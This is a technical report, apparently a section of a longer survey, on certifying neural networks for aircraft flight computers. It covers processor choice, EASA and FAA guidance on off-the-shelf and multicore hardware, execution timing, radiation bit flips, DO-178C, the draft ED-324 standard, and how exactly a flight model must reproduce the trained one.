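Once the weights are final, the developer needs a flight computer fast enough to run the network. Cima and colleagues estimate that the traffic detector needs 10 trillion operations per second. At six frames per second, that is about 1.7 trillion operations per frame, or 140,000 per pixel. Daedalean's own products need less, 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each camera, but the company expects the figure to rise as it adds functions.

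Ordinary processors have difficulty performing this many operations per second. A core that runs at 3 gigahertz and multiplies and adds eight 32-bit numbers per cycle performs 48 billion operations per second, so the detector's 10 trillion would take more than 200 cores. Four times as many 8-bit integers fit into a register, but the detector would still need about 50 cores.

### Four kinds of processor

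Besides general processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), a developer can use an FPGA or an ASIC. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic circuits the developer can configure after manufacture. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has its logic fixed at manufacture. Google's Tensor Processing Unit is an ASIC for neural networks. The table mainly follows the 2021 assessment by Cima and colleagues.

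| | Computing power | Openness | Control over arithmetic | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Too low for camera networks, enough for tracking | Some models come with certification evidence | Core count and vector width affect the order of sums | Depends on caches and other cores |
| GPU | High | Makers keep much of the hardware, drivers and microcode secret | Libraries choose the kernels, and matrix units round in undocumented ways | Depends on hidden schedulers, shared memory and changing clock speeds |
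| FPGA | High enough with a specialised design | Developers can inspect their own logic | Developers choose formats, rounding and order | Developers can control memory and caches |
| ASIC | Potentially more efficient than an FPGA | As for an FPGA | As for an FPGA, until manufacture | As for an FPGA |

Turning a large network directly into circuits is rarely practical. Cima and colleagues expect developers to configure the FPGA as a specialised processor with its own instruction set, and to write a model compiler for it. Developers then have to verify the processor design and make sure the compiler's output is correct, which is much of the effort of using an FPGA.

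*Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) calls an FPGA design a "white box", which is an advantage in certification. But this applies only to the parts whose source code the developer has, and some ready-made blocks come as finished circuitry that reveals little about its logic. An ASIC has high initial costs because the developer pays for the manufacturing masks and has to certify aspects of the chip that an FPGA maker may already have covered.

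A flight computer can also combine processors. Flaherty's *Avionics design uses ML* describes a reference design by Intel and Daedalean that pairs a Core i7 CPU with an Agilex FPGA.

### Off-the-shelf chips under AMC 20-152A

Much of the argument about GPUs concerns paperwork. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) is an "acceptable means of compliance", so applicants can either follow it to show that they meet the regulations or propose an equally safe alternative. It covers hardware at levels A to C, with fewer objectives for level C. EASA developed it with the FAA, which published its own *AC 20-152A* (2022). Objectives for commercial off-the-shelf chips have the prefix COTS. A chip with several cores or graphics processing counts as complex because nobody can realistically test every configuration.

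In CoDANN II's appendix on graphics processors, Daedalean goes through these objectives and explains why it prefers FPGAs.

COTS-2 calls for a process that gives the developer access to manuals, errata (lists of known faults) and information about design changes. At levels A and B, the developer must also consider how mature the chip is. Daedalean found that GPU makers replace their designs after a few years, which leaves little time to discover faults and makes it expensive to support a chip for the life of an aircraft. Makers also treat the equivalent of a user manual as a trade secret. Daedalean partly reverse-engineered one open-source driver, but couldn't get the information it needed to finish, even after signing the legal agreements. The company thinks aviation buys too few chips to change this.

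COTS-3 applies when a developer uses a chip outside the manufacturer's limits, for example at extreme temperatures. In the cold, the circuit that generates the clock signal may run at the wrong frequency or fail to start. Many GPUs change their voltage and clock speed in response to temperature, supply voltage and current, so the same computation can take longer at high temperatures.

Two GPUs with the same part number may differ in timing. Large chips often contain defects, so makers disable the faulty regions and sell the chips with the remaining regions working. If the disabled regions are in different places on two chips, data takes different routes across them. An execution time measured on one chip may therefore not hold for its replacement.

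AMD's Polaris 11 GPU comes with about 650 kilobytes of secret microcode, built-in programs that control the power management and the schedulers, among other things. Under COTS-4, EASA accepts microcode that the maker delivers, controls and qualifies with the chip, but the developer has to account for any other microcode. Daedalean's objection is therefore strongest when the chip has to work outside its specified conditions.

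COTS-5 requires the developer to assess the chip's errata, which are rarely available for high-end GPUs. According to Daedalean, chip makers usually fix faults silently in the driver, or leave them unfixed if the chip is no longer in production. COTS-7 requires the developer to define and verify how the hardware and software interact. At levels A and B, the developer also has to show that unused functions can't disturb the ones in use. Daedalean found no maker of a sufficiently powerful chip that would share enough information for this.

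In an FPGA, the developer's logic falls under the objectives for custom devices, while any ready-made circuits in the chip still count as off-the-shelf hardware. One of the custom-device objectives, CD-7, is to verify the timing over the expected range of temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing differences. One accepted method is static timing analysis, in which a program checks the delays along the signal paths without running the circuit. The FPGA developer has the design needed for this analysis, but a GPU customer does not.

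### Why the longest execution time is hard to bound

At 6 frames per second, a new image arrives every 167 milliseconds. If the detector regularly takes longer, it has to drop frames or fall further behind. A correct output that arrives too late is a failure, so timing is part of the network's performance. The developer needs the worst-case execution time, because the average is a poor guide to whether every output will arrive on time.

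A frozen network without branches has an advantage here because it carries out the same operations for every image. The operations in later steps may vary between images. For example, non-maximum suppression can compare every pair of boxes, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000, so the developer has to limit the number of boxes.

The hardware can make execution time vary even when the operations are fixed. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose a read takes 4 cycles if the data is in the cache and 200 if it has to come from main memory. At 1 gigahertz, a million reads, one after another, then take between 4 and 200 milliseconds. An engineer can assume that every read misses the cache, but the resulting bound may be far too high to be useful.

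To get a tighter bound, the engineer has to know what the cache contains at each read, which depends on the earlier instructions. On a multicore chip, as *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* explains, execution time also depends on what the other cores are doing. If the cores share a cache, for instance, one can push out data that another is about to use.

A GPU's scheduler makes the analysis harder still. It assigns blocks of work as processing units become free, so a short delay in one block can change which blocks later compete for memory. Without knowing the scheduler's rules, an engineer can't work out all the orders in which blocks could run, and measurements cover only the orders that occurred.

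### GPUs and AMC 20-193

EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and its FAA counterpart, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), deal with this kind of interference. Applicants have to identify the "interference channels" through which programs on different cores can affect each other, and verify that their countermeasures work. They can determine a program's worst-case execution time separately only if they have shown that other programs can't delay it significantly. Otherwise they have to confirm it on the actual chip with all the software running. EASA considers simulations less reliable for this because chip makers keep the internal mechanisms secret.

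The requirements are lighter at level C, Daedalean's target for its traffic detector. If the safety analysis doesn't require strict separation between programs, the applicant can skip the interference analysis and test everything together instead.

Daedalean's appendix, which uses a 2021 draft of this document, raises several difficulties for GPUs:

- **Allocation of work.** The document assumes that each program stays on the core where it started. A GPU assigns work as it runs, because an image has far more pixels than the GPU has processing units.
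- **Planning 1.** The applicant has to state whether the chip keeps programs separate in time and resources, and which tools will verify the software. Few such tools exist for GPUs, and engineers have to adapt them to each chip.
- **Resource Usage 1, 3 and 4.** The applicant has to document the chip's settings, its interference channels and its capacity. Daedalean could find settings that worked, but doubted that it could get the documentation to justify them. A GPU can also slow down the CPU by taking over the connection to main memory.

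Choosing kernels by timing them at run time is also a problem because it can change both the output and the execution time. Developers can choose the kernels in advance if they fix the chip and data sizes. However, a program generates these kernels from templates, and Daedalean doubts that people could review them.

The appendix also contains arguments in favour of GPUs. A network uses only a few kernels, and the cores within one block of a GPU run the same instructions almost in step. Engineers can therefore measure each kernel and build a good timing model, as long as the workload stays simple. Daedalean concludes that applying AMC 20-193 to a GPU is hard but feasible.

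The final document may also help, because it exempts interactions between cores linked only by conventional avionics data buses, a category in which it includes graphics processors that work under another core's control. It does not exempt cores that share memory or a cache, so the exemption is more likely to cover a separate graphics card than a chip such as NVIDIA's Jetson, in which the CPU and GPU share memory. Either way, the developer still has to show that the detector meets its deadline.

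### Measured execution times

*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of the delay can come from the CPU that controls the GPU. The NVIDIA team ran five image classifiers 50,000 times each on a workstation GPU while other programs kept the computer busy, using a CPU core reserved for the task to start each run. EfficientNet-B0 had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds, but its slowest run took 98 milliseconds longer than its fastest. For the other four classifiers, the difference was 1 to 2 milliseconds.

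Moving the control loop onto the GPU reduced the difference to less than 0.09 milliseconds for all five networks. In a test with a live camera, the software's processing time varied by 0.01 milliseconds instead of 1.70. The method requires fixed clock speeds and memory locations, which would also suit a flight computer.

These results make GPUs look more regular than Daedalean's account suggests, but they were measured on Linux computers and don't establish bounds for avionics. At 6 frames per second, 50,000 runs correspond to 2.3 hours of flight. A delay that occurs once in ten million frames would happen about every 460 hours, so a test of this length would almost certainly miss it.

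Running two networks on one GPU can also make them miss deadlines. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tested ways of dividing a GPU between them. On an NVIDIA A100, hardware partitions nearly eliminated missed deadlines for a medium-sized network, but a large one still missed some at high frame rates.

On a small Jetson Orin Nano, software gave each of the two networks its own processing units, but both still missed deadlines. Together the networks drew about 20 watts, close to the board's limit, and the clock speed repeatedly dropped to about half. A computation that normally takes 100 ms could then take 200 ms, more than the 167 ms available per frame. On a larger board with more power and a fixed clock speed, the same division worked almost perfectly. This supports Daedalean's concern about changing clock speeds, although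 the cause here seems to have been power rather than temperature.

Other researchers avoid the problem by designing new processors. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) describes a chip whose cores have their own local memories and reach the shared main memory only at times the compiler fixed in advance, so they don't compete for it unpredictably. *MultiVic* (2025) also proposes a multicore processor with predictable timing for neural networks. Research on GPUs continues, and France's civil aviation authority supported the project behind *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024).

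### What GPU and avionics makers offer

The appendix is the account of one company, Daedalean, which has a stake in the outcome. After exploring GPUs and ASICs, it presented its own FPGA accelerator for neural networks at a trade fair in 2024. Much of its case also rests on private dealings with GPU makers before mid-2021, which outsiders can't check.

Several companies now sell products that address parts of it. Lynx, which bought the graphics-software maker CoreAVI, says in *Safety-Critical GPU Compute* that its software is certifiable up to level A. *GPU Supply & Obsolescence Management* describes a long-term supply of GPUs screened for temperature and a certifiable circuit-board design for AMD's E9171. According to *Enabling Safety-Critical Graphics at the Mission-Critical Edge*, Lynx's drivers come with certification evidence, and its software continuously checks that the GPU is working.

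NVIDIA supports Vulkan SC, an open standard for programming GPUs in safety-critical systems. NVIDIA's *Using Vulkan SC for Safety-Critical Graphics and Real-time GPU Processing* explains that the standard moves compilation to the developer's computer and fixes memory use in advance, which removes some run-time variation. But the certification standard NVIDIA gives as an example, ISO 26262, is for cars. Intel offers its built-in GPUs with CoreAVI's libraries for avionics uses, including neural networks. For multicore CPUs, Military Embedded Systems reports that Rapita and Wind River have announced a joint product to guide developers through certification.

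These offers address the objections about supply, temperature and drivers better than those about the chip itself. Sellers call the equipment "certifiable", but the regulator still has to approve it in a particular aircraft. Evidence for a driver doesn't show how the microcode or scheduler beneath it behaves. A developer who wants to use a GPU must get that information from the chip maker, or convince the regulator that tests and independent safeguards make up for not having it.

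### When radiation flips a bit

Cosmic rays can change a network's stored weights even on a well-documented processor. They produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits a chip can release enough charge to flip a stored bit. These neutrons are hundreds of times as common at an airliner's cruising altitude as at sea level. AMC 20-152A doesn't cover these "single event effects", which EASA treats in separate guidance.

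The damage depends on the number format and on which bit flips. The table shows what can happen to a weight of 0.5. The 8-bit version uses steps of 2/255, as in the quantization example, so the machine stores the weight as 64 and reads it back as 0.502.

| Format | Lowest bit flips | Sign bit flips | Worst single flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.50000006 | −0.5 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
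| 8-bit integer | 0.510 | −0.502 | −0.502 |

In a 32-bit floating-point number, a flip in one of the 23 fraction bits changes the weight by at most half its value. But a flip in the highest exponent bit multiplies any weight smaller than 1 by 2^128, and most weights are smaller than 1. In an 8-bit integer, no flip can change the weight by more than 128 steps, or about 1.0 in this example.

A convolution uses the same weights at every position in the image, so one huge weight can spoil a whole layer's output. Later sums may exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number and become infinite, and subtracting one infinity from another gives "not a number". Under IEEE 754, that value fails the test "is this at least 0.5?", so a detector could stop reporting any aircraft while its software keeps running. In an 8-bit network whose intermediate results saturate, the error can't grow this way, but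 it may still change a detection.

A network that stores its weights in more bits will also have more bit flips. A network with 100 million weights has 3.2 billion weight bits in 32-bit form and 800 million in 8-bit form. If each bit flipped once in a trillion hours, a rate chosen only for illustration, the 32-bit network would have a flip about every 310 hours and the 8-bit network about every 1,250. The most damaging flips are those in the highest exponent bit, which is one of the 32 bits in each weight, so the 32-bit network would have one about every 10,000 hours. A developer can measure how many flips change a detection by deliberately flipping bits in a copy of the target model and rerunning the test images.

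How long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. A flipped bit in an intermediate result normally affects one frame, and a tracker may be able to compensate. A flipped bit in a weight affects every frame until the computer reloads the weight. On many FPGAs, a flipped bit can also change the circuit itself because the chip stores its configuration in memory, a disadvantage that Daedalean's comparison doesn't discuss. On a GPU, a flipped bit in the settings could change the clock speed. Under COTS-8, critical settings should be protected against accidental changes at levels A and B.

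Error-correcting memory guards against many of these faults. A common type stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Some GPUs for rugged computers have such memory, including a card with NVIDIA's Blackwell chip described in Defense and Munitions' *Abaco Systems' GRA118SL NVIDIA Blackwell 3U VPX GPGPU card*. Error-correcting memory protects stored data, but not necessarily the circuits that do the arithmetic. The flight computer can also regularly recompute a hash of the weights and reload them from a protected copy if the hash has changed, but its results for any frames processed since the last check may already be wrong.

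## What do aviation rules require of the move to flight hardware?

A developer who has chosen a flight computer and protected its memory still has to persuade the regulator that the network works on that computer. Most of what the regulator will ask for isn't law. The binding rules require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function, and they require more serious failures to be rarer. They don't mention neural networks. Most applicants follow the software standard DO-178C, which isn't law, because they would otherwise have to justify an alternative. The guidance written specifically for machine learning is recent and mostly provisional.

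### Evidence from the flight computer

Under DO-178C, the preferred tests run the finished program on the flight computer, with inputs like those in the aircraft. Applicants can also get credit for tests on an emulator, or on a simulator that runs on an office computer, but they then have to consider how the substitute differs from the flight computer, which errors those differences could hide, and how else to find them. Some tests still have to run on the real hardware, because certain errors appear only there.

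An applicant with a neural network can therefore either repeat a measurement on the flight computer or argue that a measurement made elsewhere is still valid there. That argument has to cover every difference between the two systems, including the kernels, number formats, compiler and chip. A training cluster is a poor substitute for the flight computer because it wasn't designed to imitate one.

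Repeating a test is often practical. At six frames per second, 100,000 frames take less than five hours. But testing a hundred altered versions of each frame would take about 19 days, so applicants have a reason to want the argument as well.

DO-178C is less helpful for deciding when a network has been tested enough. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. A network without branches executes all its statements on the first image, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network handles unusual images.

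### When a converter needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard specifies. Qualification means showing, with evidence about the tool itself, that developers can rely on it. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to do this at five levels, with level 1 the strictest.

A model converter that writes part of the flight program could insert an error into it. If the developer of a level C program relies on the converter's output without checking it, the converter must meet tool qualification level 3. A script that only compares the outputs of two models can't insert an error but could miss one, so it must meet level 5 if the developer relies on it.

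Compilers usually don't need qualification because developers test the compiled program. Developers can treat a converter the same way, by reviewing and testing the code it generates as if a person had written it. Nobody can review 100 million weights by eye, but a short program can compare them with the model description. That program is much easier to qualify than a converter that changes with every release.

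Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA expects applicants to qualify the training environment, including the training cluster, only if they want credit for it, for example by claiming that the training process reliably produces a safe model. The preferred approach is to rely on the training environment as little as possible and verify the frozen network instead.

### EASA's implementation objectives

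EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), gives the most detailed public guidance on the move to flight hardware. Level 1 systems assist people, and level 2 systems work in a team with them. The foreword describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. One learning-process objective (LM-15) and twelve implementation objectives (IMP-01 to IMP-12) cover the path from the trained model to the target model, which EASA calls the inference model.

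| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-15 | Record a description of the trained model |
| IMP-01 | Write requirements for the implementation, including memory, worst-case execution time and how far the two models' outputs may differ |
| IMP-02 | Validate the model description and these requirements |
| IMP-03 | Report any new requirements that arise to the system and safety engineers |
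| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimization and the tools it needs, and validate its effect on behaviour and performance |
| IMP-05 | Develop the software and hardware under suitable assurance processes, such as DO-178C for software |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has harmed the properties the model is supposed to keep |
| IMP-07 | Identify the differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the target model, and assess their effects |
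| IMP-08 | Measure the target model's performance on the test set and explain any change |
| IMP-09 | Verify that the target model is stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise |
| IMP-10 | Verify that it is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog |
| IMP-11 | Test it against its requirements on the target platform, and again with the sensors and other subsystems connected |
| IMP-12 | Confirm that the verification is complete |

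EASA doesn't set a numerical tolerance in IMP-01. The applicant has to choose one and justify it.

The tolerance also determines which optimizations count as part of the implementation. The paper allows those that don't affect the model's behaviour or performance, and gives fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolutions as examples. Both usually change the outputs at least slightly, so they meet this condition only if "behaviour" means behaviour within the tolerance, as it does in the accompanying advice on optimization. If an optimization changes the behaviour by more than the tolerance, the applicant has to take it back to the learning process and verify the changed model there. An 8-bit version of the traffic detector could be within the tolerance or exceed it.

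IMP-07 covers mathematical libraries and frameworks as well as chips. It does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform, so applicants can either repeat the verification or argue from the differences, as under DO-178C. Arguing from the differences saves only some of the work, because IMP-08 to IMP-10 still call for performance, stability and robustness tests of the target model.

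For IMP-06, EASA expects applicants to need specialised methods such as formal proof. But the paper also describes the simpler possibility of running the same test set on both models and getting the same results. Matching results wouldn't show what happens on other images, so the applicant would need a further argument for any property that is supposed to hold beyond the test set.

These objectives also apply to networks that a company buys ready-made. If the supplier delivers a version already verified on a target platform, the buyer can skip IMP-01 to IMP-05 but still has to meet IMP-06 to IMP-11. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, any later change to the flight platform or its development environment requires an analysis of which objectives the applicant has to meet again.

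### The draft standard ED-324

Industry is writing its own standard for the same process. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation equipment standards, calls it ED-324, and the engineering organisation SAE International calls it ARP6983. The two organisations formed a joint committee in 2019, and regulators take part in it.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains how the draft divides the work into two V-shaped cycles. In the first, developers design, train and verify the model. In the second, they build and verify the target model. The model description is the last product of the first cycle and the specification for the second.

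The description has to define unambiguously what each operator computes and how the operators are connected. It leaves out anything that matters only in training, such as the loss function. For the convolution that TensorFlow and PyTorch padded differently, the description would have to state on which side the zeros go, not just "automatic padding", so that a programmer who has never seen the training code could implement it correctly.

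The draft's objective for the second cycle is "semantics preservation". *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) takes this to mean that the target should exactly reproduce the execution in the training framework. Valot, Fabre and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, consider the objectives open to interpretation and think the target model may give different numbers as long as it still meets every performance limit that the trained model met. (The next section examines how to show this.) They also argue that if replication succeeds, there is no need to repeat the first cycle's verification on the target, which would save more work than EASA's objectives seem to allow.

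*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, applies the draft to a real function. Helicopters have no sensor for their total weight, so a small network estimates it at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. The team assumed level C and chose the strictest criterion, stating in the model description that the target model's output must be identical to the trained model's.

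They found it unclear how the draft connects to DO-178C, which starts from a set of high-level software requirements, so they used the network's requirements as the software requirements. Some of these are statistical. For instance, the average error must be below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, which no single test case can confirm.

They also stored the weights as a "parameter data item", DO-178C's term for data that influences a program but is managed separately from its code. Developers can then replace the weights without changing the code or its records. The retrained network would still need its own performance tests, but the developer wouldn't have to verify the program again line by line.

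ED-324 has taken longer than planned. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the publication target. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second for March 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft, with publication targeted for 31 December 2026 and the committee's next meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

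ED-324's title has also become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) used the term "process standard" for development and certification approval, but the title now refers to "considerations" for development and assurance. Even after ED-324 is published, regulators will need to recognize it before applicants can rely on it as they do on DO-178C.

### No networks at levels A and B yet

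The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before flight and then stay fixed, and only up to level C. An applicant can't use the draft if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it, too, will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items. An applicant also can't claim a lower level for the network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

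This limit allows Daedalean's traffic detector at level C, but not the company's later plan to fly the aircraft at up to level A. EASA set the limit because there is little experience with the technology and a lack of accepted assurance methods, and it intends to revisit the limit as assurance methods improve.

There is no public sign that EASA has extended its guidance to assurance levels A or B. When EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper in June, it announced that the paper would cover more learning techniques and advanced automation, in which a person may not be present. The announcement doesn't mention levels A or B, and more automation doesn't necessarily mean a higher assurance level.

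### From guidance to law in Europe

EASA can already make its guidance binding on a particular project through a "special condition", an extra requirement for designs that the existing rules don't fully cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is one such condition. EASA issued it in response to proposals to install neural networks in aircraft, and it refers to the certification specifications for small aeroplanes. It requires an applicant to comply with every applicable objective in Issue 1 of the Concept Paper (2021), which is otherwise only guidance.

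The UK Civil Aviation Authority hosts this special condition on its consultation website with a UK cover page. The text, including the reference to Issue 1, is EASA's, so it adds no separate UK requirements for the move to flight hardware. Its publication there doesn't mean the UK has adopted it.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its requirements for high-risk systems to aircraft equipment only indirectly, through future aviation rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that those rules have to take the requirements into account. The requirements include accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and human oversight, but nothing as specific as comparing how a network behaves on two computers, so EASA has to provide that detail.

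EASA's first step was NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment" published on 10 November 2025, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal will adapt them to individual fields, such as aircraft design. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. Comments on the first closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported from EASA's conference in Cologne on 10 September that the second was still to come.

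The plan for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on Issue 2 of the Concept Paper and lists the regulation on initial airworthiness among those to be amended. The IMP objectives are therefore a reasonable guide to what European law will eventually require, although their wording and legal force could change. For now, they bind an applicant only if EASA has made them a condition of the applicant's project.

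### The American approach

The FAA has not published a comparable list of objectives. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) describes the agency's strategy, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise as using existing processes wherever they work and starting with less critical functions. Where those processes fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance in an "issue paper" for that project.

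Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, went through this process with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results for the trained model. The FAA then approved an issue paper that explains how such evidence can satisfy the existing rules.

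In principle, EASA and the FAA expect much the same of the move to flight hardware. Both accept DO-178C, so an applicant to either needs evidence from the flight computer or a reason why other evidence is valid there. EASA specifies more in advance, with objectives that explicitly cover each conversion, the tolerance between the two models and the differences between platforms. An FAA applicant has to work out with the agency which of these need evidence beyond what DO-178C already requires.

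The FAA's approach suits a small network on a conventional processor, where ordinary software tests can resolve most questions about the implementation. It is less helpful for a large vision network, because the developer can't tell beforehand how much disagreement between the two models the FAA would accept. EASA doesn't set a limit either, but it requires applicants to propose one. ED-324 could narrow the gap, since the FAA wants to rely on industry standards and EASA follows the committee's work. Until then, a company that wants approval from both regulators can use EASA's list to plan its tests and offer the same results to the FAA.

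## How closely must the flight model reproduce the trained one?

EASA asks applicants to propose a tolerance for differences between the trained model and the target model, but doesn't specify a value. Zero is the hardest tolerance to achieve but the easiest to justify, because with a looser one the applicant has to show which of the trained model's test results still hold for the target model.

### Identical, close, or close on average

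Cima and colleagues rank the possible conditions by strength. Let f(x) be the correct answer for input x, f1(x) the trained model's output, f2(x) the target model's output, and m the distance between two outputs.

| Condition | In symbols | What carries over to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | f2(x) = f1(x) for every x | Every property of the outputs |
| Close outputs | m(f1(x), f2(x)) < ε for every x | Properties that depend on m, with an allowance for ε |
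| Identical or close on average | f2(x) = f1(x) with probability above 1 − ε′, or the average of m is below ε | Average performance on the expected inputs, with a similar allowance |

Suppose the trained model always places the edge of a box within 3 pixels of the true edge, and the target model always places it within 0.5 pixels of where the trained model does. The target model is then within 3.5 pixels of the true edge. If a little sensor noise moves the trained model's edge by at most 1 pixel, it moves the target model's by at most 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 pixels, because the two models can differ by 0.5 pixels both with and without the noise. A yes-or-no decision is guaranteed to stay the same only if the scores are far enough apart, as with the 2ε rule for classifiers.

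The average conditions are much weaker. If the two models agree on all but one tile in a thousand, the target model's error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher. But the tiles on which they disagree could all contain gliders. A test of how the trained model responds to noise around one image also doesn't carry over to the target model, because the two may disagree on that image.

Cima and colleagues also doubt that developers can always prove a useful condition. Quantization usually makes identical outputs impossible, pruning usually involves more training, and the effect of a complete change of hardware and software is hard to bound. If results vary between runs on the training hardware, the developer must also decide which run counts as f1. They propose establishing the properties directly on the flight hardware instead, which the next section examines.

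Valot and colleagues ask only that the target model still meet the trained model's requirements, but even they prove this in practice by keeping the two models' outputs close.

### Four levels of detail

How closely the two models' outputs match depends on how much of the computation they share. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of specification, each including those above it in the table. The example is a unit with two inputs, y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b.

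| Level | What the specification fixes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0, mathematics | The formulas, in exact arithmetic | The formula for y |
| SL1, number format | The format of every number, and what happens when a result doesn't fit | All numbers have 32 bits, and a result that is too large becomes infinite |
| SL2, order of operations | Every elementary step in sequence, and the approximations for functions such as exp | p = w1·x1, then q = w2·x2, then r = p + q, then y = r + b |
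| SL3, hardware | The circuits and registers that carry out each step, and how they round | One fused multiply-add computes r from w2, x2 and p |

At SL3, even the compiler matters. Some processors have registers that hold more digits than a number in memory. If the compiler runs out of registers and temporarily moves r to memory, the processor rounds it an extra time. A C programmer can make this rounding consistent by declaring r "volatile", which forces the program to write it to memory every time.

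The trained model is always at SL3, because it runs on a real machine. An exporter may discard the details of SL2 and SL3, and the code generator and compiler for the flight computer then make choices that may differ from the original ones. Reproducing more of the original choices brings the two models' outputs closer together but takes more effort.

### What ONNX leaves open

Valot and colleagues describe the model with an ONNX file. ONNX mostly provides SL0, although some operator definitions lack critical details. It does not reach SL1 because it records the format of each number without defining what happens when a result is out of range. For example, it doesn't specify whether a sum of 8-bit integers that is too large should saturate or wrap around.

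*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which describes a standard language for stating properties of networks to be verified, adds that ONNX has no formal semantics. This means that no mathematical definition specifies what an ONNX file computes precisely enough for proofs. People who verify networks also sometimes fail to record which version of ONNX they used. A model description for an aircraft has to state the version.

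A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing a stricter profile of the ONNX format for safety-critical systems. It began in 2024, and Roy and colleagues report that it has not announced a release date. In *Dependable AI*, Critical Software, itself a member, lists Airbus, Thales and ONERA among the other members. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn describes the aim as meeting industrial safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard. This is a lot of work because ONNX has many operators. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a verification tool, counts 193.

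The first results cover a small subset. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code that accompanies a 2026 paper from the group, shows the method:

1. A document describes the operator in words, formulas and examples, and lists the restrictions on its inputs.
2. Engineers translate the formulas into Why3, a language for writing programs and proving things about them.
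3. They write a second Why3 version with loops and arrays like those of a C program, and prove that it computes what the first version defines.
4. Why3 extracts C code from the second version.

Critical Software explains that a companion paper treats whole graphs in a similar way. The definition leaves the execution order partly open, and the researchers prove that their implementation is deterministic and correct. The resulting code can serve as a trusted reference for testing faster kernels. The proofs cover only the Why3 programs, so a developer still needs evidence that the extraction and the C compiler are correct.

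A finished profile would give the flight software programmer an unambiguous specification, but it wouldn't include the order in which the training cluster added its numbers. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* includes more of this kind of detail by extending another exchange format, NNEF, to describe how a program executes. An engineer who splits an operator between two cores can then record the split as a traceable change to the description.

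### What bit-exact replication costs

To match the trained model bit for bit, a developer has to recover its SL2 and SL3 choices from the training framework and repeat them on the flight computer. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the result applies to only one version of a framework that changes regularly. An earlier attempt they cite, with a network for the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, proved expensive because so many factors affect the result.

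Code generators can automate part of the work. ACETONE, from researchers in Toulouse, converts a description of a trained network into plain C code that computes one layer after another. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues designed it so that engineers can trace the code and calculate its worst-case execution time with the analysis tool OTAWA (*ACETONE*, 2022). ACETONE doesn't guarantee outputs that match the training framework's bit for bit, but *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes them as very close, within numerical error.

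Sometimes the outputs match anyway. In *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva reports early measurements on six networks. The largest error was zero for three of them, including one that uses integers. Two others, which use smooth activation functions (tanh and sigmoid), differed only in about the last bit, as expected if two libraries approximate those functions differently.

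A tolerance is meaningful only relative to the scale of the output. The sixth network, for ACAS Xu, differed by 0.0046, which would be large for a confidence between 0 and 1. It could be ordinary accumulated rounding if the outputs were around 3,000, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0002 apart there.

Plain C code is also slow. De Albuquerque Silva (2023) acknowledges in *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* that ACETONE's convolutions were inefficient at first. A later version added the matrix method. After such a change, a developer who needs bit-identical outputs has to compare them again.

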